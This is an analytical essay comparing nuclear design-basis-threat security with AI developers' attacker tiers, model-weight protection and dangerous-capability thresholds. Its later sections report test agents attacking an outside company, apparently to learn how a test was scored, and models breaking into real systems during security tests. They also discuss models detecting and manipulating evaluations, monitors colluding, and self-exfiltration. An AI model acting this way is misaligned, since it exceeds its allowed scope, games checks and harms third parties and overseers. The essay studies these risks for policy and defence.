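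The most direct way to refute the argument would be to run exercises at a sample of plants with mock attackers who fall outside the profile. If guards stopped them about as often as they stop the usual mock force, tests based on the profile would be a good guide to how guards would perform against other threats.

Evidence that terrorists keep to their methods after defenders have prepared for them would also strongly support using a fixed profile. The record so far suggests that they adapt. As governments protected official and military targets better, terrorists turned more to businesses and private citizens. American reactors have not suffered a successful terrorist attack, but this settles little, because it could reflect either strong defences or a lack of serious attempts.

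Finally, an auditor with the right clearance could check whether each excluded capability would do little damage or is beyond what terrorists can obtain. If every one met at least one of these conditions, it would do no harm that cost and duty had influenced the decisions. GAO did part of this check for the 2003 revision.

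## Attacker tiers in the protection of AI models

Like the NRC, companies that develop advanced AI models cannot judge whether their security is good enough until they decide which attackers to prepare for. The asset they guard most closely is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Several define their security goals by the attackers they claim to stop, which is the closest AI counterpart to a design basis threat.

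### Why companies guard the weights

Training a model is expensive, but running it is cheap. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs. The thief needs only suitable computers and the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND estimated the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words, about four for every three words). At that price a stolen model could write a 100,000-word book for

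100,000 × 4/3 ÷ 1,000 × $0.005 ≈ $0.67.

The developer also loses control of how the model is used. It can block dangerous requests and close accounts on its own servers, but not on a copy running elsewhere. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

Weights are easier to guard than the ideas behind them because they are so large. An engineer can remember an architecture, but not terabytes of numbers. A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. Suppose, for example, that the weights take up one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) and the limit is 10 megabits per second. A full copy would need

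8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds,

or about nine days. Like a barrier at a nuclear plant, the limit gives the defenders time to notice and respond.

### RAND's five tiers

RAND sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories (OC1 to OC5), each of which includes all the abilities of the categories below it. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match. For example, a system at SL3 should probably stop attackers up to OC3.

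| Tier | Kind of attack | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One person, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred people, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A thousand people, up to $1 billion |

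To work out what each security level requires, the researchers listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. They interviewed 32 experts, including six government information security specialists and eight senior security staff from AI companies, and had experts score from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each tier. A countermeasure belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the method it blocks. Eight methods scored 1 for the three lower tiers and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company aiming for SL3 does not need to defend against them.

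RAND publishes the size of an OC4 operation, whereas the NRC keeps the equivalent numbers for its design basis threat secret. But RAND's tiers are not binding. They also put every attacker on a single scale, which RAND admits is a simplification. For example, an employee with a small budget and the right password may succeed where a well-funded outsider fails.

The scores describe a single operation, and RAND warns that repeated attempts make a success more likely. If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. Like the nuclear profile, a tier describes the attackers' strength but not how often they will try.

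The experts largely agreed about the three lower tiers but much less about the two upper ones. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND concluded that anyone who judged advanced attacks only by those detected would underestimate them. NRC staff face the same difficulty when they rely on past attacks to decide what belongs in the profile.

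### What others have built on the tiers

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since applied the same five tiers to the techniques that make AI models better. It lists 44 ways of stealing these techniques and proposes five matching levels of protection. It calls this framework descriptive, meaning that the framework estimates what protection a given insight would need but does not say that a company must provide it.

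The most demanding work concerns SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first issued in March and updated in June, turns SL5 into 43 controls adapted from a US government catalogue of security measures. It targets 2028 or 2029 and begins with buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to arrange. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes an urgent national effort to reach SL5 and warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

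If he is right, the tiers will need revising, because they classify attackers by staff and money. A model that does the work of skilled people lets ten attackers mount an operation that used to take a hundred. A company could then keep its SL3 rating even after the groups it was supposed to stop had become able to defeat its defenses. There is some evidence for this. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, a threat report by Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. This is a strong claim from a company describing misuse of its own product, and it covers only skill. States also have access to communications networks and recruited employees. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also published by Anthropic, questions whether technical sophistication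 is still a good measure of how much risk an attacker poses.

### The attackers that developers name and leave out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, included a list of attackers that looked much like a design basis threat. The policy's ASL-3 standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered political hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make the excluded attackers much more dangerous.

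The NRC's commissioners excluded some capabilities because private guards could not reasonably be expected to face them, whereas Anthropic excluded attackers who would gain little from a stolen model. Anthropic's reason is sound as long as testing confirms that the gain is small, but it weakens as models improve, because a better model is worth more even to a state.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It argued that the biological and chemical danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that bypasses the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It concluded that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. Eight days later the company announced it was applying the standard to a new model. The argument may be right, but a company that narrows its attacker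 profile just before it has to meet the standard invites the suspicion that GAO described at the NRC.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The version in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of 8 July, no longer sets out which attackers are in and out of scope. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

- For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The industry should take precautions against "opportunistic theft".
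- For models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons of this kind, Anthropic plans to apply the same protections to more uses. The industry would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".
- For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans research into resisting the best-resourced attackers. The industry would probably need SL4 and protection against malicious insiders up to the company's chief executive.

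The stronger attackers now appear mainly in the industry column, whose measures Anthropic does not promise to adopt by itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if those measures are needed to keep everyone safe, a company that does less is by its own account doing too little. Anthropic argues that one careful company cannot keep the overall risk low, and that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

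This defence also works partly for security. If several companies hold equally capable models, thieves can go to the least protected one, just as attackers in Bier's model move to the weaker target. But if one company leads the field, thieves cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere. Anthropic partly accepts this, saying it will delay development if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

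In its Frontier Safety Roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes to remain highly protected against most attackers but cannot guarantee how effective its protections will be against future ones. In May it had doubted that networks cut off from the internet would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to move some systems into isolated environments soon, though it had done little on the physical security to match. It has also begun checking that a model's outputs come from the intended weights, to guard against secret tampering. Tampering with a model is comparable to sabotage at a nuclear plant, but RAND's levels cover only theft.

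Google DeepMind borrows the tiers more directly. Its 2025 safety framework recommended security around SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company thus recommended protecting more valuable models against more capable attackers.

OpenAI bases its security requirements on what a model can do. Under a passage of its Preparedness Framework quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of models used inside AI companies, a model that reaches or approaches "Critical" capability needs extra safety and security controls during development, even if OpenAI never releases it. The passage does not specify an attacker. The essay praises the principle but finds the details vague or missing, and it puts leading companies at about SL3, which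 means they are not secure against a determined state.

### The company's duty and the state's

| Question | American power reactors | Developers of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the attacker? | The NRC | The company |
| Do intelligence agencies feed the choice? | Yes, NRC staff review their reports | They have no formal role in it |
| Who tests the defence? | The NRC leads mock attacks through 2028 and will then watch the licensee's | The company and outsiders it hires |
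| Who handles stronger attackers? | For aircraft and foreign enemies, the federal government | Nobody has formally taken on the task |
| Can anyone limit the damage? | Yes, with equipment that licensees must keep | Only in part, because nobody can recall a copy |

Regulators have begun to ask AI companies which attackers they defend against. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to specify the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, but each company still chooses them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes companies' own policies as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

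An AI company may know better than a regulator which security measures its engineers can work under. But it also pays for those measures and competes with rivals who may spend less. POGO accused the NRC of letting the nuclear industry's budget shape the design basis threat. AI companies' budgets can have the same influence without any lobbying, because the companies themselves decide which attackers to defend against.

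The companies also lack much of the information the choice requires. Government specialists helped RAND score general types of attack, but a company can't learn from those scores who is targeting it this year. In *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo on national security policy for AI, Rosen and Covino want the National Security Agency to extend its industry partnerships to AI developers and their data centres to help detect threats. Companies would join voluntarily. The memo also recommends that the government develop standards for high-security data centres.

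Outside testing is harder to assess because companies publish little about it. In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, still on its website, Anthropic (2026) intended to hire outside experts to simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders. In October 2026 it reported precise results for a different kind of test, in which an automated system trying to get past its biological weapons filters matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. No comparable results are public for attempts to steal model weights.

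Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports by people with no financial interest in the company. The review is compulsory when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information from the public version, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it. A review that the trust requests may stay private. METR has already reviewed part of one report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the reasoning about automated research, not the security of the weights. Such reviewers assess a written argument and do not test the defence itself, as a mock attack would. A company can hire its own attackers to run that test, but it decides what they may try and what the public learns.

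The largest difference between nuclear and AI security is in who must defend against adversaries beyond the design basis threat. Section 50.13 excuses nuclear plant licensees from defending against an enemy of the United States because the armed forces are supposed to. No such rule divides responsibility between AI developers and the government. Blockchain News quotes RAND's view, which Anthropic has cited, that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. What governments should do was outside the scope of RAND's 2024 study.

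Nobody therefore has a duty to stop attacks by the most capable states, although companies name them and researchers describe them in detail. This is worse than the nuclear position because in nuclear security someone is at least responsible for dealing with an airliner attack. It is better in another respect, since the public can see that the gap exists and roughly how capable the attackers in it are.

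Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service would be harder for a government than guarding a reactor's airspace. An air force can protect a reactor without entering the building, but to keep weights from being copied, the government would have to monitor the company's networks and perhaps vet its staff. The company would lose some privacy and speed, and officials would gain access to the technology they were protecting.

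### After a theft

RAND excluded from its study plans for limiting the harm after a theft, though it called them important. A nuclear operator can pump water into a damaged reactor, but an AI developer has no equivalent way to make a stolen model safe.

Thieves need a lot of computing power to run the largest models, and they may have to rent it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands to take them down have more effect. This helps against criminals but hardly against a state with its own data centres, and it helps less as computers get cheaper.

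Others can prepare for the harm itself. Anthropic plans to work out the most likely ways a model could contribute to new biological or chemical weapons, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early. Such measures resemble a plant's portable pumps, because they would help whether the attackers used stolen weights, a model whose filter failed or no AI at all. But public agencies, not the company that lost the weights, would have to carry them out. A developer suffers only part of the harm from a theft, so it has less reason than society does to prevent one.

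### People and models on the inside

The nuclear profile includes an insider, which the NRC kept in 2003 over the industry's objections. RAND places insiders in the third of its five tiers, and its experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. In 2025, Anthropic went against both precedents by excluding the most dangerous insiders. Its 2026 recommendations include them again, but at the level of capability where AI could automate research, and as advice to the industry.

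An incident in 2026 involved people with much less access than an engineer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at outside data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used models they were not authorized to use. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was reachable this way for about two weeks without the filters that block biological questions. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it. The contractors got much of what a thief would want, the use of a powerful model without its safeguards, but a standard that counts only stolen weights would not have recorded the incident because they took none.

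Some authors now count the developer's own model as an insider. It may write code, handle research data and work on the systems used to train its successor, so it has access that an outside attacker would have to break in to get. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies list every model they use internally, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave. For each model, the company would assess its capabilities, its access, and the consequences if it turned against the company or tried to copy itself outside the company's systems. Riskier models would get stronger security than publicly released ones, enough to resist at least OC4 attackers. Anthropic has adopted part of this idea. By January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both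 human and AI)".

People disagree about how urgent this is. In February 2026 Anthropic considered the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models very low. In August it raised its risk estimate for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in three of these incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company had switched off the models' safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left the models connected to the internet.

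These models attacked because testers had asked them to attack something, and none was trying to steal its own weights. But an insider can do damage without being disloyal. The tests show that a model will use access nobody meant to give it, which is a reason to limit its access whatever its motives.

Neither the tiers nor the nuclear methods fit well when the insider is an AI model. The tiers rank attackers by budget and staff, which a model does not have. The nuclear methods assume one or a few insiders, but a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. Nuclear operators vet employees to reduce the risk from them. The nearest equivalent for a model is to test its behaviour before trusting it, but Anthropic concedes in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate such tests. A second model could serve as a guard, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns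 that the two might collude.

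## Fixed scenarios in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

Guarding a model's weights does not stop people from misusing the model through the ordinary product, so before a release, developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm. Many of these tests use a fixed scenario that specifies an actor, a route and a harm. For example, a person with a science degree (the actor) might use a chatbot to learn laboratory skills (the route) and make a known biological weapon (the harm).

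### From a scenario to a threshold

The scenario determines whom testers recruit and what they ask participants to do. Testers can't let anyone carry out the harmful act, so they substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills. Some participants can use the AI model, while others can use only web search. The difference in performance between the groups is the uplift, the improvement that comes from the AI. A threshold is the level of capability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

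Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety document published with the model in July, describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

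Neither threshold contains a number. Anthropic judges whether a model has reached them by weighing automated tests, trials with human participants, attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous help, and third-party assessments. Because it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, Anthropic assumes that its stronger models do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2, and it had several of the same weaknesses that led to that decision.

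A model below the CB-2 threshold may help considerably with new weapons. In June, Anthropic thought that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it ran without safeguards, yet placed it below the threshold. Under the current wording, a model must be able to replace the specialist a team lacks, not just help a team of experts.

OpenAI's levels for cyberattack describe what the model can do but don't specify an attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of the thresholds that OpenAI and other developers used in 2025. The table splits some of these thresholds, and Anthropic's two, into the parts of a scenario.

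| Threshold | Actor | Route | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a top specialist | Design and use a new weapon, with the model as the specialist | Potential for catastrophic harm |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Not named | Model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws | Attackers can operate on a larger scale |
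| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Not named | Model does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated |
| Amazon, Critical (cyber) | A moderately skilled person | Model helps find valuable new flaws and automates their use | Not stated |
| Google, Cyber uplift Level 1 | Not named | "High-impact cyber attacks" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

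On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level and said it would limit access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

### One trial from start to finish

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public test of a scenario like CB-1. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week. Their five tasks together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

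The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI and got goals for the tasks but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Before the work began, the researchers publicly registered their main measure, which was how many people finished the three central tasks.

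| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, by a difference of one person. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this good for the AI group about three times in four.

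It would be easy to read too much into this null result, because so few people finished. The statistical range around the main result runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Before the trial, the researchers had expected AI to multiply it by

40.4 ÷ 18.8 ≈ 2.1,

which lies inside that range. So the trial rules out the expected number of finishers but not the expected relative effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few finishers, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

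Other measures favoured AI more. The AI group completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated an effect of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure, but it suggests that the help was modest and probably real.

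The records also show why AI didn't help more. In one task, the models often gave wrong answers that novices could not easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Heavy AI users did no better at growing cells than light users, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

### What the trial leaves out

The actor was a paid novice, usually an undergraduate, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists may get more from the same models because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

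The route left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, since participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But other rules made the trial harder than reality. Participants had eight weeks, couldn't ask another person for help and weren't allowed to study at home, while a determined person could take years and get help from a friend with a biology degree. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so the 5.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often real attempts would succeed.

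The models in the trial were also soon outdated. Two new ones came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The researchers caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer tools built for biology make fewer errors. No comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to be public. Anthropic's decision to treat its 2026 models as CB-1 is a precaution about stronger models, so it doesn't contradict the trial.

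### An actor outside the scenario

In a scenario like this one, a person wants to do harm and the model helps. In a different kind of case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

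The skill involved would count under OpenAI's levels because they don't depend on who the attacker is. But the Critical level describes a model that attacks when given "only a high-level desired goal", and nobody had set an attack on Hugging Face as the goal. A test can be a fairly accurate measure of a model's ability to attack and still not account for the possibility that the model will use that ability during the test.

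Anthropic did have a scenario in which the model itself is the actor. It concerns misaligned AI systems that are heavily relied on, have access to sensitive assets, and can act autonomously and hide what they do. In the card for Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic rated this risk as very low. Six days later it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations during security tests. The scenario did not cover these break-ins because they resulted from ordinary instructions and a badly configured test, not from a model with bad aims hiding its actions.

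### Narrow thresholds and vague ones

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the cyber thresholds of companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They found that many of the thresholds rely only on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and are weakly linked to evidence. In one of their examples, from early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. They conclude that a complex attack no longer implies a skilled attacker. If that is right, a threshold written around a "moderately skilled" person may be based on the wrong kind of attacker.

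They are equally critical of vague thresholds, which they associate mainly with governments. Testers can't recruit participants or choose a task to measure "additional expected harm at severe scale", as Google's level in the table would require, and a company could almost always argue that its model falls below such a line. Hong's trial, by contrast, could have produced evidence against either side of the debate, because the researchers had fixed the actor, the tasks and the measure of success in advance. This is the best argument for fixed scenarios, and it closely resembles the NRC's argument that a profile without limits could not be tested.

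Jackson and colleagues want thresholds that are broad enough to follow the risk and precise enough to measure. They propose Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked variables and attach probabilities to each. A much simplified example, with invented figures, shows the advantage. Suppose 10 per cent of fraudulent emails get past the filters, 5 per cent of the people who receive them click, and 20 per cent of the clicks lead to a loss. Then each email causes

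0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

losses on average, or one loss per thousand emails. Now suppose AI makes the emails twice as persuasive and lets criminals send three times as many. Total losses rise sixfold. A test based on the narrow scenario "can the model write a more convincing email?" would find only the doubling.

Such a network still contains only the variables someone thought of. A network for cyberattack drawn in June 2026 would probably have included criminals and states but not a test-taking agent. The National Research Council had the same problem with nuclear weapons sites, where it found no comprehensive basis for listing what a creative adversary might do.

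### Nuclear words and nuclear discipline

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a harsher criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and write mainly about military uses. They argue that AI firms have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from nuclear and military engineering but use them without their original substance. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and setting. Society decides separately how much risk is acceptable. They credit this division of labour to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and held that experts should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

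Engineers can express such a level as a number. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a standard scale on which equipment in the most demanding class may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. The Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds in the table contain no comparable figure. Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that the companies decide for themselves how much risk the public should run.

The complaint about numbers is fair by the standard of nuclear safety, but nuclear security doesn't meet that standard either. The NRC attaches no probability to "high assurance", and the commissioners chose the attacker in the design basis threat by judging what a private guard force could reasonably face. AI thresholds are rather like the design basis threat in this respect. The complaint about who decides is stronger. The NRC is a public regulator that had to answer comments on its 2007 rule, defend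 it in court and open its files to GAO's auditors. By contrast, Anthropic wrote CB-1 and CB-2, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

Khlaaf and Myers West also hold that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model in the abstract. They note that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never a "generic" vehicle. This supports fixed scenarios, since each one specifies a setting. But a company that sells one model for every purpose would need a very large number of scenarios, and passing some of them would be little evidence that the model is safe in the others.

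### The nuclear argument applied to AI tests

In the nuclear argument, four premises led to the conclusion that a plant can pass its tests and still face a high risk. The first premise, that money and tests follow the profile, largely holds for AI. When Anthropic treats a model as CB-1, it adds filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report ways around those filters, and protection against theft of the weights. Dangers without a threshold don't automatically trigger these measures.

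The second premise, that nobody tests the defences against anything outside the profile, is less true of AI. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 also covers cyberattacks, simulated influence campaigns and surveillance, all outside its formal thresholds for catastrophic risk. These extra tests cost little because a developer can run an automated test thousands of times, while the NRC leads a mock attack on a nuclear plant once every three years. Expensive tests are more likely to be neglected. Anthropic says it may skip trials with human participants for models that are not the most capable, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

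Skipping those trials also fits the third premise, that cost and duty shape what testers leave out, as does the division of work among outside testers. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release under an agreement that covered only the model's effect on AI research, so biological weapons were outside its task. The most realistic trial of a weapons scenario would also be a crime, a reason for exclusion that had no part in the nuclear argument.

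According to the fourth premise, a capable attacker picks the route the defenders didn't prepare for. People who want to misuse AI can do this easily, by rewording a request or trying another company's model. The July attack suggests that the premise can hold without an enemy, because agents that search persistently for ways to finish a task will sometimes find an unguarded route. From the outside, this looks much like an attacker's choice.

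The conclusion also holds for AI, where the public evidence for it is better than in the nuclear case. No attacker is known to have used an excluded capability against an American reactor, and the break-in at Y-12 involved people well within the profile. The July attack, by contrast, came from outside the scenario. It wasn't a catastrophe, though, and it doesn't show that the thresholds for biological weapons have a similar gap. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cyber that February, so its agents' skill should not have been a surprise, but the scenario didn't cover where or why they might use it.

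### Where the comparison fails

OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months, whereas nuclear plants had eighteen months to prepare for the new attacker after the 2003 revision of the design basis threat. A reactor's design hardly changes between mock attacks, so a good result stays informative for a while. But a good result for an AI model may be out of date by the time researchers publish it.

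Nuclear planners can also list target sets and block every attack on the list by guarding one item in each set. AI developers have no such list, because the things at risk are other people's computers and health, which developers don't control. CB-2 is a partial exception because it is built on the assumption that every attempt at a new weapon needs scarce specialists. This works only as long as specialists are the main barrier.

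A design basis threat describes one attack on one site, but a popular model has a very large number of users. If 1,000 novices attempted the central tasks in Hong's trial, 66 would finish at the internet group's rate of 6.6 per cent. The researchers' pooled model estimated that AI raised the success rate on those tasks by a factor of about 1.3, which would add around 21 people. That figure is uncertain and could well be zero. But an uplift too small for a trial of 153 people to detect could still matter across a large population, and a threshold defined by help to one person doesn't reflect this.

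Finally, AI developers often write the scenarios for their own tests. METR had ten working days of access to Opus 5.5, used five tasks, and called its evaluation preliminary. It states that it didn't aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that Anthropic could review and edit its text before METR signed off on the final version. Nuclear security has been better protected against this because the NRC has written both the attacker profile and the mock attacks. The difference will shrink once the NRC hands the exercises to licensees after 2028.

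### Reviewing scenarios on fixed dates

One possible remedy is to require a company to re-examine its scenarios on dates set in advance, whatever has happened in the meantime. The NRC reviews its design basis threat every year. A year is too long for AI, since OpenAI's first High model and its first Critical model both came in 2026. A review every three months, or before each major release, would fit better.

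Companies already revise their thresholds, and a revision can loosen a scenario as well as tighten it. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons that were updated since the previous report. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes to company policies, records that the older CB-2 wording focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer wording requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to the entry. The new test appears harder for a model to meet. Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it might have been harder to place below the old threshold.

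Fixed dates would help with this, because a company couldn't choose to rewrite a threshold when a model was about to cross it. Running the old scenario alongside the new one for a time would also help. If researchers repeated Hong's trial with 2026 models and changed nothing else, the comparison would show how much the models had improved, which a trial with new tasks couldn't do.

However, scheduling a review doesn't ensure that it will consider new kinds of actor. A review in June 2026 would have covered the same list of actors as the previous one unless somebody had thought to ask about agents in a test.

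### Reporting whatever weakens a safety claim

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the second remedy, a legal duty to report incidents, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", an argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. The case would be broken down into specific claims, such as that the model can't help a technically trained person who isn't a security expert find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could investigate, and could require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, including those that had no incident.

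This definition is attractive because nobody has to foresee the actor. An event counts because of its effect on the argument, and near misses count too. Some developers already write arguments in a suitable form. In its August report, Anthropic divides its case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, and the seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient." Any serious incident by a route the company had not listed would weaken that claim.

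Anthropic has already done something like this voluntarily. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, ties its higher rating of misalignment risk to the break-ins during security tests. Later that month, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the company had added test scenarios "modeled on real incidents". The NRC also enlarged its adversary profile after attacks, but it took eighteen months or more, while Anthropic took weeks. The new scenarios may still match past incidents better than future ones.

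As written, Ortega's rule would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it applies only to models released to the public and these agents were taking a test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for models they use internally, and after July 2026 there is a good reason to require it. The 24-hour limit also starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were probably responsible, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then. A victim's report would have reached the government sooner, so the duty to report should probably not rest on developers alone.

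A developer could also protect itself by making only a few narrow claims in its case, since few events could weaken them. An agency would have to reject cases that claim too little, and would need staff who understood the models well enough to recognize such cases.

Incident rules also depend on the first incident doing limited damage. It is reasonable to hope for this with many cyberattacks, because engineers can close the gap and restore the systems afterward. With a biological weapon, the first event that weakens the safety case might be an epidemic. Only near misses would give useful warning, and a developer may never learn of those that happen in a private laboratory.
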